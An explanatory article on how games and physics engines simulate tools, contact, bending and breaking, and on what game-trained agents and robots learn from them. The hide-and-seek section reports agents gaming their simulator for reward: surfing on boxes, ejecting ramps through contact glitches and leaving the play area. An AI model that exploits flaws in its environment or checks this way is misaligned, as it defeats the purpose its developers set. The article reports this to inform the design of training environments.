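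Several of these reasons barely apply to AI training. A training environment doesn't need to entertain anyone, and a single agent doesn't need multiplayer networking. Bugs do matter, since an agent can learn to exploit them. Still, the poor physics of a typical game partly reflects what its developers wanted, so games are weaker evidence than they may seem of how hard flexible interaction is to simulate.

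### Games that compute more

Some developers have made physics central to play. In Half-Life 2 (2004), the player can load one end of a seesaw with concrete blocks to climb the other. The physics engine computes the balance, so the solution depends on weight rather than on a rule about blocks. But the crowbar does a set amount of damage. Players of Besiege (2020) build siege machines from a catalogue of parts, and the joints can give way under load. This allows many unscripted designs, but they can't carve a new part.

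**Teardown** goes much further with breakage. It builds objects from *voxels*, small cubes on a regular grid, so the program stores the inside of a wall as well as its surface. When a blow removes some voxels, the program checks whether the object has split, creates new objects from the pieces, and reconnects or removes any joints. The physics engine then moves the pieces. Players have to use this destruction to complete their objectives, for instance by opening a shortcut through a building.

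Teardown doesn't fully model why things break. Its commands cut holes in a grid but don't simulate how cracks spread through a stressed material. A heavy roof can also stay up on very little support. 80 Level's *This Real-Time Voxel Building Demolition Is So Satisfying* reports that the developers have a prototype structural integrity system meant to make destruction more physically believable.

**Noita** represents materials more broadly, in a two-dimensional world where nearly every pixel belongs to a simulated substance. Under the rules Purho describes, the program moves a pixel of liquid down if there is space below it, and otherwise tries left and right. It swaps two liquids if the upper one is denser, so oil floats on water. For fire, it picks a random neighbouring pixel and ignites it if the material is flammable. If the neighbouring pixel is water, it turns to steam, which follows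 the liquid rules upside down.

These local rules produce events that nobody scripted, such as burning oil spreading across a pool until it reaches open water. Solid objects such as crates also consist of pixels, and if a fire or an explosion cuts one in two, the program calculates new shapes for both halves. To run fast enough, the program divides the world into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, updates only the parts that are changing, and processes the squares in four alternating groups so that no two processors alter the same pixel.

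But Noita's materials don't carry loads realistically, and most stone stays in place without support. After a large explosion, the program looks for suitable areas and turns them into falling sand or loose chunks. The player mainly acts on the world with magic wands, which draw spells in a way Purho compares to a card game.

*Tears of the Kingdom* comes closest to everyday tool use. Nintendo dealt with its faulty gates by making every moving object respond to physics. According to Digital Trends, a gate became a piece of material such as wood with a motor and a chain. The game calculates an object's volume from its shape, and its mass from the volume and the material. A wheel has a body, a shaft and a motor, and it drives a vehicle forward through friction with the ground.

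Players found uses for objects that the designers had not planned. *Zelda*, a news report on Nintendo's talk, describes players propping a gate open with an object meant to weigh down a switch. Nintendo also gave a portable cooking pot a flexible joint to keep it level on slopes, and players used the joint in vehicle suspensions and robot arms.

The developers still used some shortcuts. In Shacknews' *How Breath of the Wild's cogs shaped The Legend of Zelda*, Takayama says they linked two cogs with a constraint that passes on the rotation, so the force doesn't depend on one tooth pressing against the next. They also made boards and slabs thicker than real ones, which players found easier to see and handle. They then adjusted the weights because the calculated ones felt too heavy. The glue holds a machine together regardless of what its parts are made of, and cooking still follows recipes.

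The table compares these games by the five requirements for flexible tool use.

| Game | Contact forces | Use depends on shape | Lasting changes to materials | Unscripted combinations | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | Very few | Hardly | Blocks removed or replaced | Some, from blocks and machines | No |
| Half-Life 2 | Between loose objects | Yes, for loose objects | Few | Yes | No |
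| Besiege | Between parts and at joints | Yes | Parts break and burn | Yes | No |
| Teardown | Between solid objects | Yes | Detailed breakage | Yes | No |
| Noita | Between solid objects | Partly | Burning, freezing, mixing, breakage | Yes | No |
| Tears of the Kingdom | Between solid objects | Yes | Few | Yes | No |

A player can feel an impact through a vibrating controller, but not how heavy a tool is or where it presses on the hand. None of the six games computes a grip, either. In Tears of the Kingdom, for example, the hero uses magic to lift and turn objects from a distance.

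### Games of 2025 and 2026

Recent releases show that games still handle objects very differently. In 2026, Minecraft gained a creature called the sulfur cube, which can swallow a block. The release notes say it then "becomes a physical object", which players can push around. Its new properties include bounciness (the share of its speed it keeps after a collision), friction and air drag. These are real physical quantities, but a designer set their values by category. A cube containing wood is fast, bouncy and able to float, one containing ice slides, and one containing stone is slow but also very bouncy. There are twelve such categories, and blocks outside a cube don't gain these properties.

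LEGO Voyagers lets players connect loose bricks in many ways, but every brick is rigid and ready-made. Teardown's multiplayer mode is a considerable technical achievement that lets more players share the game's existing kind of destruction. Gustafsson, Teardown's creator, is also working on a new engine. According to 80 Level's *See What's New In Teardown Creator's Custom Voxel Physics Engine*, it focuses on better physics and divides each update into shorter steps.

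Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) describes state-of-the-art games as "far from supporting" flexible interactions. That was already too sweeping for rigid objects, which players could combine in some unscripted ways in Half-Life 2 in 2004. Tears of the Kingdom has since built a very large game around such combinations. For other parts of tool use, the description still fits these games in 2026. A player can prop open a gate with whatever is at hand, but can't feel a screwdriver begin to slip, bend a wire into a hook, or chip a stone until it has a cutting edge.

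## What agents trained in games have learned about tools

Agents can learn to use objects in ways that nobody programmed, even in a world with simple physics. A famous case is the hide-and-seek game that a team at OpenAI built in 2019. It relied on competition between agents, which Ngo later mentioned as one possible ingredient of an environment for AGI.

### The hide-and-seek experiment

Two teams, hiders and seekers, play in an arena with movable boxes, movable ramps and randomly generated walls. The arena runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. At each step, the hiders get a reward of +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Every game starts with a preparation phase in which nobody earns a reward and the seekers can't move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. Agents lose reward if they stray too far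 outside the play area. No reward depends on using a box or a ramp.

An agent can push itself along, turn, grab an object and move it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

The teams learned by playing each other, so each new strategy gave the opponents a new problem to solve. Six strategies appeared in turn. Packt Hub, a technology site, reported how many episodes the main steps took.

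1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders dragged boxes together, locked them and sheltered behind them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Only 10 million episodes later, hiders began taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.
5. By 380 million episodes in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
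6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

Runs that updated the policy on smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth strategy within the allowed number of episodes.

Competition seems to have mattered too. For comparison, the researchers trained agents in the same arena by rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved objects around without obvious purpose. Their behaviour became less meaningful as the researchers counted more details of the arena as part of the situation.

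### What the agents did not have to learn

Moving a ramp to a wall and climbing over it counts as tool use by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck's definition, but the simulation left out much of the difficulty. The grab action attached the object to the agent, so the agent never had to decide where to put its fingers or how hard to squeeze. Locking was even less realistic, because no force could move a locked box, whereas a real barricade holds only if it is heavy enough or well braced.

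The program also gave each agent exact data about the objects in its view, so the agents didn't have to recognise objects in camera images. During training, the part of the system that estimated how well a game was going received data about hidden objects too. Researchers call this kind of exact information, which a real robot can't read, *privileged state*.

The agents still had to learn which object to fetch, where to put it and when. No rule connected ramps with walls, so the seekers' use of ramps depended on the ramp's slope and the wall's height. In this way the arena supported flexible interaction better than Minecraft does. But its boxes never bent or broke, and agents could not cut objects or join them together, so they could not have built a ladder there however long they trained. A Quanta Magazine article quotes the question of whether such agents would one day "invent" one.

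OpenAI's team also tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks, such as counting objects, locking boxes in a particular order and building a shelter to order. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did better than agents without it on many of these tasks, but they didn't learn drastically faster or score much higher. They could place boxes precisely when hiding from seekers, but they couldn't use this skill elsewhere without a lot of new practice. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned each skill in a form too closely tied to the original game, and expected more varied environments to help.

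### Surfing on boxes

The team had expected hiding, chasing and forts, according to Quanta Magazine, but not the box surfing of the fifth stage. Box surfing wouldn't work in reality, because a person who stands on a crate and pulls its edge forwards also pushes it backwards with their feet, and the two forces cancel. The simulated agents had no feet. The program moved them by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent that climbed onto a box and grabbed it could drag the box along from above.

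Some hiders also exploited the way the engine handled contact to force ramps out of the arena. Some seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Before the team penalised leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box out of it and kept running.

Reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that earns more reward, even if it exploits a simulator error. More training also uncovers rarer errors. Box surfing took nearly four times as many episodes to appear as ordinary ramp use. A game studio can tolerate a glitch that one player in a million discovers, but an agent that plays hundreds of millions of episodes has a good chance of finding it, and will then use it whenever it increases reward.

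A robot policy that learned to drive simulated nails by exploiting an error in the contact forces would be useless with a real hammer. More accurate contact calculations might have stopped the hiders from ejecting ramps, but they would not have prevented box surfing, which came from a simplification in how the agents moved. Developers therefore need to check an environment's actions and rewards as well as its physics engine.

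### Worlds with many tasks

DeepMind tried greater variety in XLand (2021), a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and goals to pursue in them. Its agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They then made progress on nearly all of a set of new tasks, and some of them propped up slabs as ramps to reach higher ground. This physical tool use was much like that in hide-and-seek, since an agent could pick up a slab with a single action and place it where its shape was useful.

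A follow-up agent, AdA (2023), faced hidden rules under which two objects that touched could turn into a third. Over a few attempts at an unfamiliar task, it worked out the rules about as quickly as people did. But these rules resemble Minecraft's crafting recipes. The agent learned which objects to bring together, and the program turned them into a new one.

The Kinetix agent trained on random puzzles and then solved many designed by humans. It had to handle more of the physical interaction itself, controlling motors and thrusters attached to flat shapes to make one particular shape touch another. Everything it does depends on forces and collisions, but it has no hand, and the objects are all rigid.

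Agents trained in Minecraft have learned to make tools through long sequences of actions. In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent called VPT on about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. Another model had labeled the videos with the keys and mouse movements the players had probably used. With further reinforcement learning, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Making one involves gathering wood, making successively better tools and finding diamonds deep underground, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agent assembled each tool in a menu and used it by holding down a button.

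*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes a single agent trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini language model that receives images of the screen and sends back key presses and mouse movements. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing, and it was then trained further with reinforcement learning. In the games it trained on, it roughly doubled the previous SIMA agent's success rate and came close to experienced human players. It nearly matched people at interacting with and managing objects, but was further behind at gathering resources and fighting.

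One of the training games, Space Engineers, gives the player a drill, a grinder and a welder. To use them, SIMA 2 has to select the right one, get into position, aim and press a button. In the commercial games, the automatic tests often detect success from on-screen text, so an agent told to make a stone axe succeeds when a message appears showing that it has one. SIMA 2 can also interpret an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. Knowing what an axe is for is part of using one, and a language model can learn that from text. But in these games the agent never learns what happens when the axe is blunt or glances off the trunk.

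SIMA 2 could also act in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a learned video model. In new environments, it could improve its play using tasks and rewards from Gemini. The SIMA Team hopes that such skills will eventually transfer to robots.

### From gameplay to robots

Other researchers have begun to test this directly. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, recorded 335 hours of people playing 31 games, including Grand Theft Auto V, Minecraft and Stardew Valley. They trained a model to infer the players' key presses and mouse movements from video, and used it to label another 1,055 hours of gameplay from YouTube. They then trained a second model, with one billion parameters, first on this gameplay and then on demonstrations of robot tasks. The table compares its success rates with those of the same model trained without the gameplay.

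| Test | No gameplay | 259 hours of recorded play | Recorded play plus labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, all LIBERO tasks | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Simulated arm, long LIBERO tasks | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Simulated arm, Meta-World tasks | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Simulated navigation | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, putting a cube in a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The largest gain was on long tasks, which require several steps in order. The additional videos improved navigation, especially when the instructions were misleading, but made the simulated arm slightly worse at handling objects. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects needs precise human examples, while navigation depends more on high-level planning. The evidence from the real arm is weak, since each version had 30 attempts and the improvement was three extra successes.

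In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 20 games from the same collection. They started with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands. Training it on gameplay before the final robot training raised its success rate on the simulated LIBERO tasks from 85.9% to 90.55%. Of the 40 tasks, 24 improved, 10 got worse and six stayed the same. The number of successes in 50 attempts rose from 14 to 30 for putting two mugs on their plates, but fell from 42 to 24 for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket.

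In Zhou and colleagues' study, performance on the long tasks improved by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 39.4 in Choi and colleagues' study. Zhou and colleagues' model may have gained less from the games because it had already learned from robots how to carry out a sequence of actions. The version with gameplay also received more training, so the comparison can't isolate how much of the overall gain came from the games.

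Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested tool use more directly in *From Gameplay to Policy*. They built a cooking game for virtual-reality headsets in which players follow recipes with their bare hands while the game records 26 joints in each hand. Using ten hours of play, they trained a model to predict from an image where a hand should take hold and where it should move next. They then combined this model with a policy for a real humanoid robot with a two-fingered gripper, and gave the robot ten human-guided demonstrations of each task.

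| Real-robot task | Demonstrations only | Added model, no game data | Added model trained on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 10/20 | 11/20 | 14/20 |
| Pouring | 8/20 | 8/20 | 12/20 |
| Using a tool, such as a ladle | 12/20 | 9/20 | 15/20 |
| Total | 30/60 | 28/60 | 41/60 |

The middle column shows that the larger network alone did not cause the improvement. The total gain is also less likely to be due to luck than the gain on Choi and colleagues' real arm, although 20 attempts are too few to say much about tool use in particular. In simulation, game data raised the average success rate by 10 points when the policy had five demonstrations of a task and by 4.3 points when it had 50. Gameplay apparently taught the robot things it could also have learned from more demonstrations.

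Li and colleagues deliberately transferred places and goals rather than movements. Their "contact point" records the position of the player's palm at the moment of grasping, but not the pressure. The game also doesn't simulate liquid; it calculates the volume by multiplying how full a container is by its capacity, and tracks that volume as the player pours. A robot can learn from this where to hold a jug and where to take it, but not how quickly thick soup will pour out.

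These studies offer some evidence that gameplay teaches robots navigation, the order of steps and where to grasp objects. None of them measured timing separately or tested whether the games improved control of force or grip. It's hard to see how the games could have improved either, since a recording of key presses contains no forces. Videos of real hands have a related weakness. *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (2026) points out that models that compress such videos can lose the details of fingertip contact and its physical effects. In all three studies, any knowledge of how hard to grip would have had to come from something other than the games, most obviously the robot demonstrations.

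### Learning an unfamiliar game

Some researchers doubt that AI systems have become good at games. In New York University's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, Julian Togelius, a professor at the university, and his colleagues argue that reinforcement learning produces specialised systems that can fail when the colours on the screen change. Planning programs need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern games can't provide. Language models play unfamiliar games poorly, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software built for each game.

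Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI system has to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that people usually work out even totally new mechanics in under ten hours. In the NYU interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said that all the language models "absolutely suck" on his own benchmark.

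Newer results have made this verdict outdated for one type of game. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of puzzle games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent sees only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

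The best verified score on the benchmark's semi-private games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with a harness that preserves earlier reasoning.

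Preserving a model's reasoning can make a large difference, and it isn't the game-specific help that Togelius and his colleagues object to, because it contains no information about any game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Smaller systems have improved as well. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The model learned each game only by testing ideas and writing down what it found.

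AI can therefore now learn at least some unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that this holds for every game. Its games are turn-based, so the agent can think between moves without a time limit, and they don't require steering or aiming skill. SIMA 2 played fast three-dimensional games, but only after training on a large amount of human play.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, which it used to track the game and plan its actions. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan by running it. In effect, the agent builds its own simulator, whereas Allen and colleagues had to give their model one for the Virtual Tools game. This approach works well when a world consists of coloured cells that change according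 to exact rules, but a program that predicts when a screwdriver will slip out of a worn screw would have to calculate contact forces.

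## How physics engines compute contact, bending and breaking

Atoms repel each other when pushed close together, which stops a screwdriver from sinking into a screw. Friction comes from microscopic bumps on two surfaces, which stick, deform and catch as the surfaces slide. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain that simulating these processes directly is infeasible at the scale of a robot. Physics engines therefore use mathematical rules that reproduce only the large-scale effects: solid surfaces don't pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy.

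### One update of a rigid-body engine

Most engines used in robotics treat objects as rigid, so six numbers are enough to describe a hammer's position and orientation. To advance the simulation by one time step, the engine does four things.

1. It finds contacts. A scene with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might touch, or 4,950 pairs for 100 shapes. The engine rules out most of them with quick tests on boxes drawn around the shapes. For each remaining pair, it computes the nearest points, the gap between them, and the *normal*, the direction at right angles to the surfaces.
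2. It sets up the equation of motion for every joint and loose object.
3. It solves for the contact forces.
4. It uses those forces to compute new speeds, and the new speeds to compute new positions.

The equation of motion is Newton's second law, written for a whole machine:

M a + b = u + Jᵀ f

Here a is the list of accelerations, and M contains the masses and the resistance to turning. The term b collects gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, u contains the motor forces, and f contains the contact forces. The matrix Jᵀ converts each contact force into its effect on the joints, such as the twist that a push on a fingertip causes at the knuckle. The engine knows everything in this equation except a and f. Once it has found f, it can calculate a and move the world forward by a time step Δt:

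v⁺ = v + a Δt

q⁺ = q + v⁺ Δt

The symbols v and q stand for the speeds and positions at the start of the step, and v⁺ and q⁺ for those at the end.

Errors can enter at the first stage. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for placing contact points, in which no method gave correct results in every test. Sharp edges on detailed shapes cause particular trouble, and many tools have sharp edges.

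### The rules for touching and sliding

Two quantities describe how a pair of surfaces press on each other: the gap d between them and the normal force f_n that pushes them apart. They have to satisfy three conditions:

d ≥ 0,  f_n ≥ 0,  d × f_n = 0

Two surfaces can't overlap, can push but not pull on each other, and exert no force on each other across an open gap. An engine that works in time steps applies these conditions to the gap it predicts for the end of each step.

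Coulomb's law limits friction:

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

The friction force f_t acts along the surface and cannot exceed μ f_n, where f_n is the normal force and the coefficient μ depends on the two materials. While the surfaces stick, friction takes whatever value within this limit prevents sliding. Once they slide, friction equals μ f_n and points against the motion.

For example, a 0.5 kg hammer lying on a bench presses down with 4.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, friction can reach 2.45 newtons. A sideways push of 2 newtons does not move the hammer, but a push of 3 newtons makes it slide, and the remaining 0.55 newtons accelerate it at 1.1 metres per second squared.

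Solving this for one contact is easy, but a hand may touch a hammer at 15 points. Each contact can separate, stick or slide, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations, and the force at each point affects the others. Solvers don't try the combinations one by one, but according to Beker and colleagues, no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve the exact problem efficiently in every case.

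The exact rules may also have several solutions. A table with four rigid legs can stand still with its weight split among them in many different ways. Similarly, the rules may determine how a hammer moves but not how hard each finger presses on it. The solver returns one of the possible answers, and which one can depend on its starting guess or the order in which it processes the contacts. An agent that senses force through its fingertips would then be learning partly from how the solver works.

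### Why engines relax the rules

Engines simplify the problem to get a fast and reliable answer, often by changing the friction limit. In three dimensions, the forces that Coulomb's law allows form a cone, and many engines replace it with a pyramid, whose flat sides make the equations easier to solve. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on correcting simulated collisions with real data, points out that friction may then not point directly against the motion. Friction also varies in strength with direction, and a four-sided pyramid inside the cone can make it up to 29% too weak.

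Another simplification makes the whole problem *convex*, meaning that any local best answer is also the overall best. But it links sliding to separation, so a sliding object rises slightly off the surface. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, gives the gap as about μ × sliding speed × Δt. A scraper moving at 1 metre per second with μ = 0.5 and 2-millisecond steps would float about a millimetre above the paint.

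MuJoCo, the engine behind the hide-and-seek arena, also makes contact soft. It lets surfaces overlap a little and pushes them apart more strongly as the overlap grows. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives an approximate formula for a single contact:

a = s × a_ref + (1 − s) × a_free

Here a_free is the acceleration the object would have without the contact, and a_ref is the acceleration that a damped spring would give it to remove the overlap. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the contact. MuJoCo doesn't allow s to be exactly 1, which would make the contact perfectly hard. Some softness ensures that the equations have only one solution and lets the engine calculate force from motion. That calculation is impossible with perfectly hard surfaces, because a person pushing a rigid wall doesn't move, however hard they push.

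According to the documentation, soft contact is physically realistic as well as convenient, because all real materials deform and designers often make the parts of a robot that touch things soft on purpose. Perfectly hard contact is therefore an approximation too. This argument is reasonable, but it only holds if the simulated softness matches that of the real material.

A calculation shows how far apart they can be. For an object resting on one contact point, a is zero and a_free is the downward pull of gravity, g. If the spring has stiffness k, the formula gives an overlap of

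depth = (1 − s) g / (s k)

With s = 0.9 and k = 2,500 per second squared, the object sinks 0.44 millimetres. Its mass cancels out, so an anvil sinks no deeper than a hammer. Abuelsamen stresses that the depth results from the stiffness someone chose. In MuJoCo, every object also recovers its shape before the next contact, so a thumb pressed into putty leaves no dent.

### Slipping grips and false rebounds

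Softness causes a more serious problem in the direction of friction. In the simplest soft model, a contact produces friction only in response to movement. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slips downwards however hard the fingers press, and they call this *creep*. With s = 0.9 and typical damping, the same kind of calculation gives a steady slide of about half a centimetre per second, so the pen would fall out of the hand within half a minute.

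MuJoCo has an optional pass, called NoSlip, that solves for friction again without the softness. It suppresses creep, but the documentation calls it an ad hoc correction that occasionally makes complicated contacts unstable. Abuelsamen adds that MuJoCo Warp, a version of the engine for graphics processors, doesn't support NoSlip. Researchers who use that version for its speed therefore have to limit creep in other ways, such as making the contacts stiffer.

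Engines can also get rebounds wrong. The basic non-penetration rule makes two colliding surfaces stop moving towards each other, but it doesn't make them bounce. Engines usually set bounciness with a single number, although a real rebound also depends on the speed of impact and the shapes of the objects. Correcting an overlap can also cause a rebound. To correct an overlap of 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step, an engine has to separate the objects at 1 metre per second, fast enough to throw one of them 5 centimetres into the air. Engines therefore often correct only part of the overlap at each step.

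Solvers introduce further errors by stopping before they reach an exact answer. One common method adjusts one contact at a time, over repeated rounds. Ten rounds are enough for typical robot models, according to MuJoCo's documentation, but the method performs poorly when light and heavy objects touch. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) reimplemented the main methods and found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. Abuelsamen describes one of its tests, in which several solvers failed on stacked cubes whose masses differed by a factor of a million. A hammer is only about a hundred times as heavy as a nail, but gripping it adds many simultaneous contacts that are close to slipping.

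Walking is easier to simulate because a walking robot touches the ground at only a few points and soon lifts its feet again. In the same tests, the choice of contact method made hardly any difference to walking on flat ground. An engine's success with walking is therefore weak evidence that it can simulate a firm grip.

Some engines solve the exact rules. Beker and colleagues recommend such methods for grasping and for moving objects within the hand, because both depend on friction to keep the object from slipping. These solvers have weaker guarantees of reaching an answer, but one of them, Kamino, runs many simulations at once on a graphics processor. Engines can therefore avoid creep and floating, which come from particular shortcuts, while still running in parallel.

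### A hammer blow within one time step

Even exact contact rules give wrong results if the time step is too long. Suppose a 0.5 kg hammer head moving at 5 metres per second hits a nail and stops in 1 millisecond. As with the rock and the tent peg, the average force is momentum divided by time:

0.5 × 5 / 0.001 = 2,500 newtons

Suppose too that friction in the wood resists the nail with a steady 2,500 newtons, and that the nail's mass is negligible. The nail then moves 2.5 millimetres before the hammer stops.

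Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator, advances its standard task for the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, in steps of 1/120 of a second, or 8.3 milliseconds. The hammer blow lasts about an eighth of one step. If the hammer has reached the nail at the start of a step, the solver computes the average force needed to stop it by the end of that step, which is only 300 newtons. The wood can resist with up to 2,500 newtons, so the simulated nail doesn't move, however many times an agent hits it.

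The table repeats the calculation with other time steps, using the update equations for speed and position given above.

| Time step | Computed force | Nail moves | Steps per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 ms | 300 N | 0 mm | 120 |
| 1 ms | 2,500 N | 0 mm | 1,000 |
| 0.5 ms | 2,500 N | 1.25 mm | 2,000 |
| 0.1 ms | 2,500 N | 2.25 mm | 10,000 |
| 0.01 ms | 2,500 N | 2.48 mm | 100,000 |
| Exact answer | 2,500 N | 2.5 mm | |

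A 1-millisecond step gives the correct force, but the hammer's new speed is zero, so it doesn't move. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds reduce the error in the nail's movement to 10%, but require 83 times as many steps as in the Isaac Gym task.

Long steps also make collisions harder to detect. A hammer head moving at 5 metres per second travels 4.2 centimetres in an 8.3-millisecond step. It could be above the nail at one step and inside the wood at the next, unless the engine checks the path in between.

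A developer could avoid the short steps by writing a special rule for nails. Dividing the hammer's kinetic energy of 6.25 joules by 2,500 newtons gives the right distance of 2.5 millimetres. But the developer would also have to decide when the rule applies, much as a Minecraft designer decides what a pickaxe can mine.

The step size needed also depends on the engine. Abuelsamen describes a test in which MuJoCo's developers simulated an arm and hand holding a capsule, and looked for the longest step at which the hand kept its grip in each of four engines. These limits differed by a factor of 500, from milliseconds to tens of microseconds, and MuJoCo's was the longest. The test used simplified shapes, and the developers left open whether better tuning would have helped the game engines.

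Shorter steps don't always slow training in proportion, because the computer also spends time updating the policy. In the timings published for MuJoCo Playground, a set of training environments, physics takes only a few per cent of the total. If physics took 5% of the time, making it take 83 times as long would make training about five times slower. A developer could probably accept that for a task that needs hammering. If physics took half of the time, the same change would make training 42 times slower.

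### Materials that bend and flow

If an engine models objects as rigid bodies, neither a hammer nor a sponge can bend. To simulate a deformable object, an engine has to track how its parts move relative to one another. The main methods differ in how they divide up the material.

The **finite element method** divides an object into small pieces, often tetrahedra. The engine compares each piece's present shape with its original shape, uses a law for the material to calculate the internal forces, and applies them to the corners. For a simple block, the force is

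F = E × A × (change in length / original length)

where E is the stiffness of the material and A is the area under pressure. A rubber pad with a stiffness of 1 million pascals, an area of 1 square centimetre and a thickness of 1 centimetre pushes back with 10 newtons when a finger compresses it by a millimetre. The method suits rubber fingertips, springy blades and other solids that keep their general form. It has trouble when the pieces become extremely squashed or when the object splits.

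*PhyVisGen* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses finite elements to simulate a robot gripper with soft fingertips. As the gripper closes, the fingertips bend around the object and the area of contact grows, as on a real gripper. At each step the program finds the positions that minimise a single total energy, which includes terms for motion, bending, friction and the robot's joints. Another term is a barrier that rises without limit as two surfaces approach, so they never overlap. The program solves for the fingertips, the arm and the object together, so a force on a fingertip also pushes back on the arm.

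Stiff materials take a lot of computation to simulate with finite elements. The simplest time-stepping method is stable only if each step is shorter than the time sound takes to cross one element. Sound crosses 1 millimetre of steel in about 0.2 microseconds, so steel elements of that size need about 5 million steps per simulated second. For soft rubber elements of the same size, the limit is about 30 microseconds per step. *Implicit* methods, such as that of Zheng and colleagues, can take longer steps but must solve a large set of equations at each step.

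The **material point method** represents a material as particles that carry mass, velocity and a record of how much the material around them has deformed. At each step, the engine transfers this information to a grid, calculates the forces there, and uses the result to move the particles. It then resets the grid, so the material can stretch, mix and separate without tangling a mesh. The method therefore suits dough, snow and wet sand. It blurs details smaller than a grid cell, so a thin blade or a narrow gap needs a very fine grid. A stretched object can also break simply because its particles have moved more than a cell apart.

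Other particle methods compute forces without a grid. In *smoothed particle hydrodynamics*, which engines mainly use for liquids, the simulation estimates the density around each particle from its neighbours, and pressure pushes particles out of crowded regions. The method handles splashes well because the liquid's surface can break up and rejoin. Thin films and small drops are harder to simulate because they need many particles. A litre of water contains about 8,000 particles at a spacing of 5 millimetres, but a million at 1 millimetre.

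**Position-based methods** simulate cloth and rope by adjusting the positions of points directly. The engine first moves every point as if nothing connected it to the others. It then shifts the points until neighbouring ones are roughly the right distance apart again, and calculates their speeds from how far they moved. This is fast and rarely becomes unstable, which makes it popular in games. In the original version, however, a material becomes stiffer when the engine makes more rounds of corrections, so the same rope may stretch easily at one setting and hardly at all at another. Later versions largely fix this, but the forces are still inaccurate if the engine stops correcting early. This is a serious problem for a robot learning how hard to pull a knot tight, though it matters little for a flag in a game.

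All these methods need further rules to simulate permanent changes. An ordinary elastic law returns every object to its original shape, so a wire bent into a hook would spring straight again. To keep the hook, the engine needs the stress at which the metal yields and a description of how it behaves afterwards.

### Cutting, cracks, threads and liquids

A simulation of cutting has to compute contact and also split the object. The edge of a sharp knife is a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, while a finite element model of a carrot might use pieces several millimetres across. With contact forces alone, the knife would just dent the carrot. The developer has to add a rule for when the material separates, then split the mesh along the blade's path and give each half a new surface. The force on the knife also has to account for the energy needed to create those surfaces, or a blunt knife would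 cut as well as a sharp one.

Cracks depend on details that may be invisible. A standard formula gives the stress at which an existing crack starts to grow:

σ = K / √(π c)

Here K is the material's toughness and c is the length of the crack. Glass has a toughness of about 0.75 megapascals times the square root of a metre. With a scratch 0.1 millimetres deep, it can break at a stress of about 42 megapascals. With a scratch a hundredth as deep, it takes about 420, so two panes that look identical can differ tenfold in strength. An engine can simulate how a crack spreads if given the flaw's location, but a developer who wants glass to break in realistically varied ways has to supply realistic flaws.

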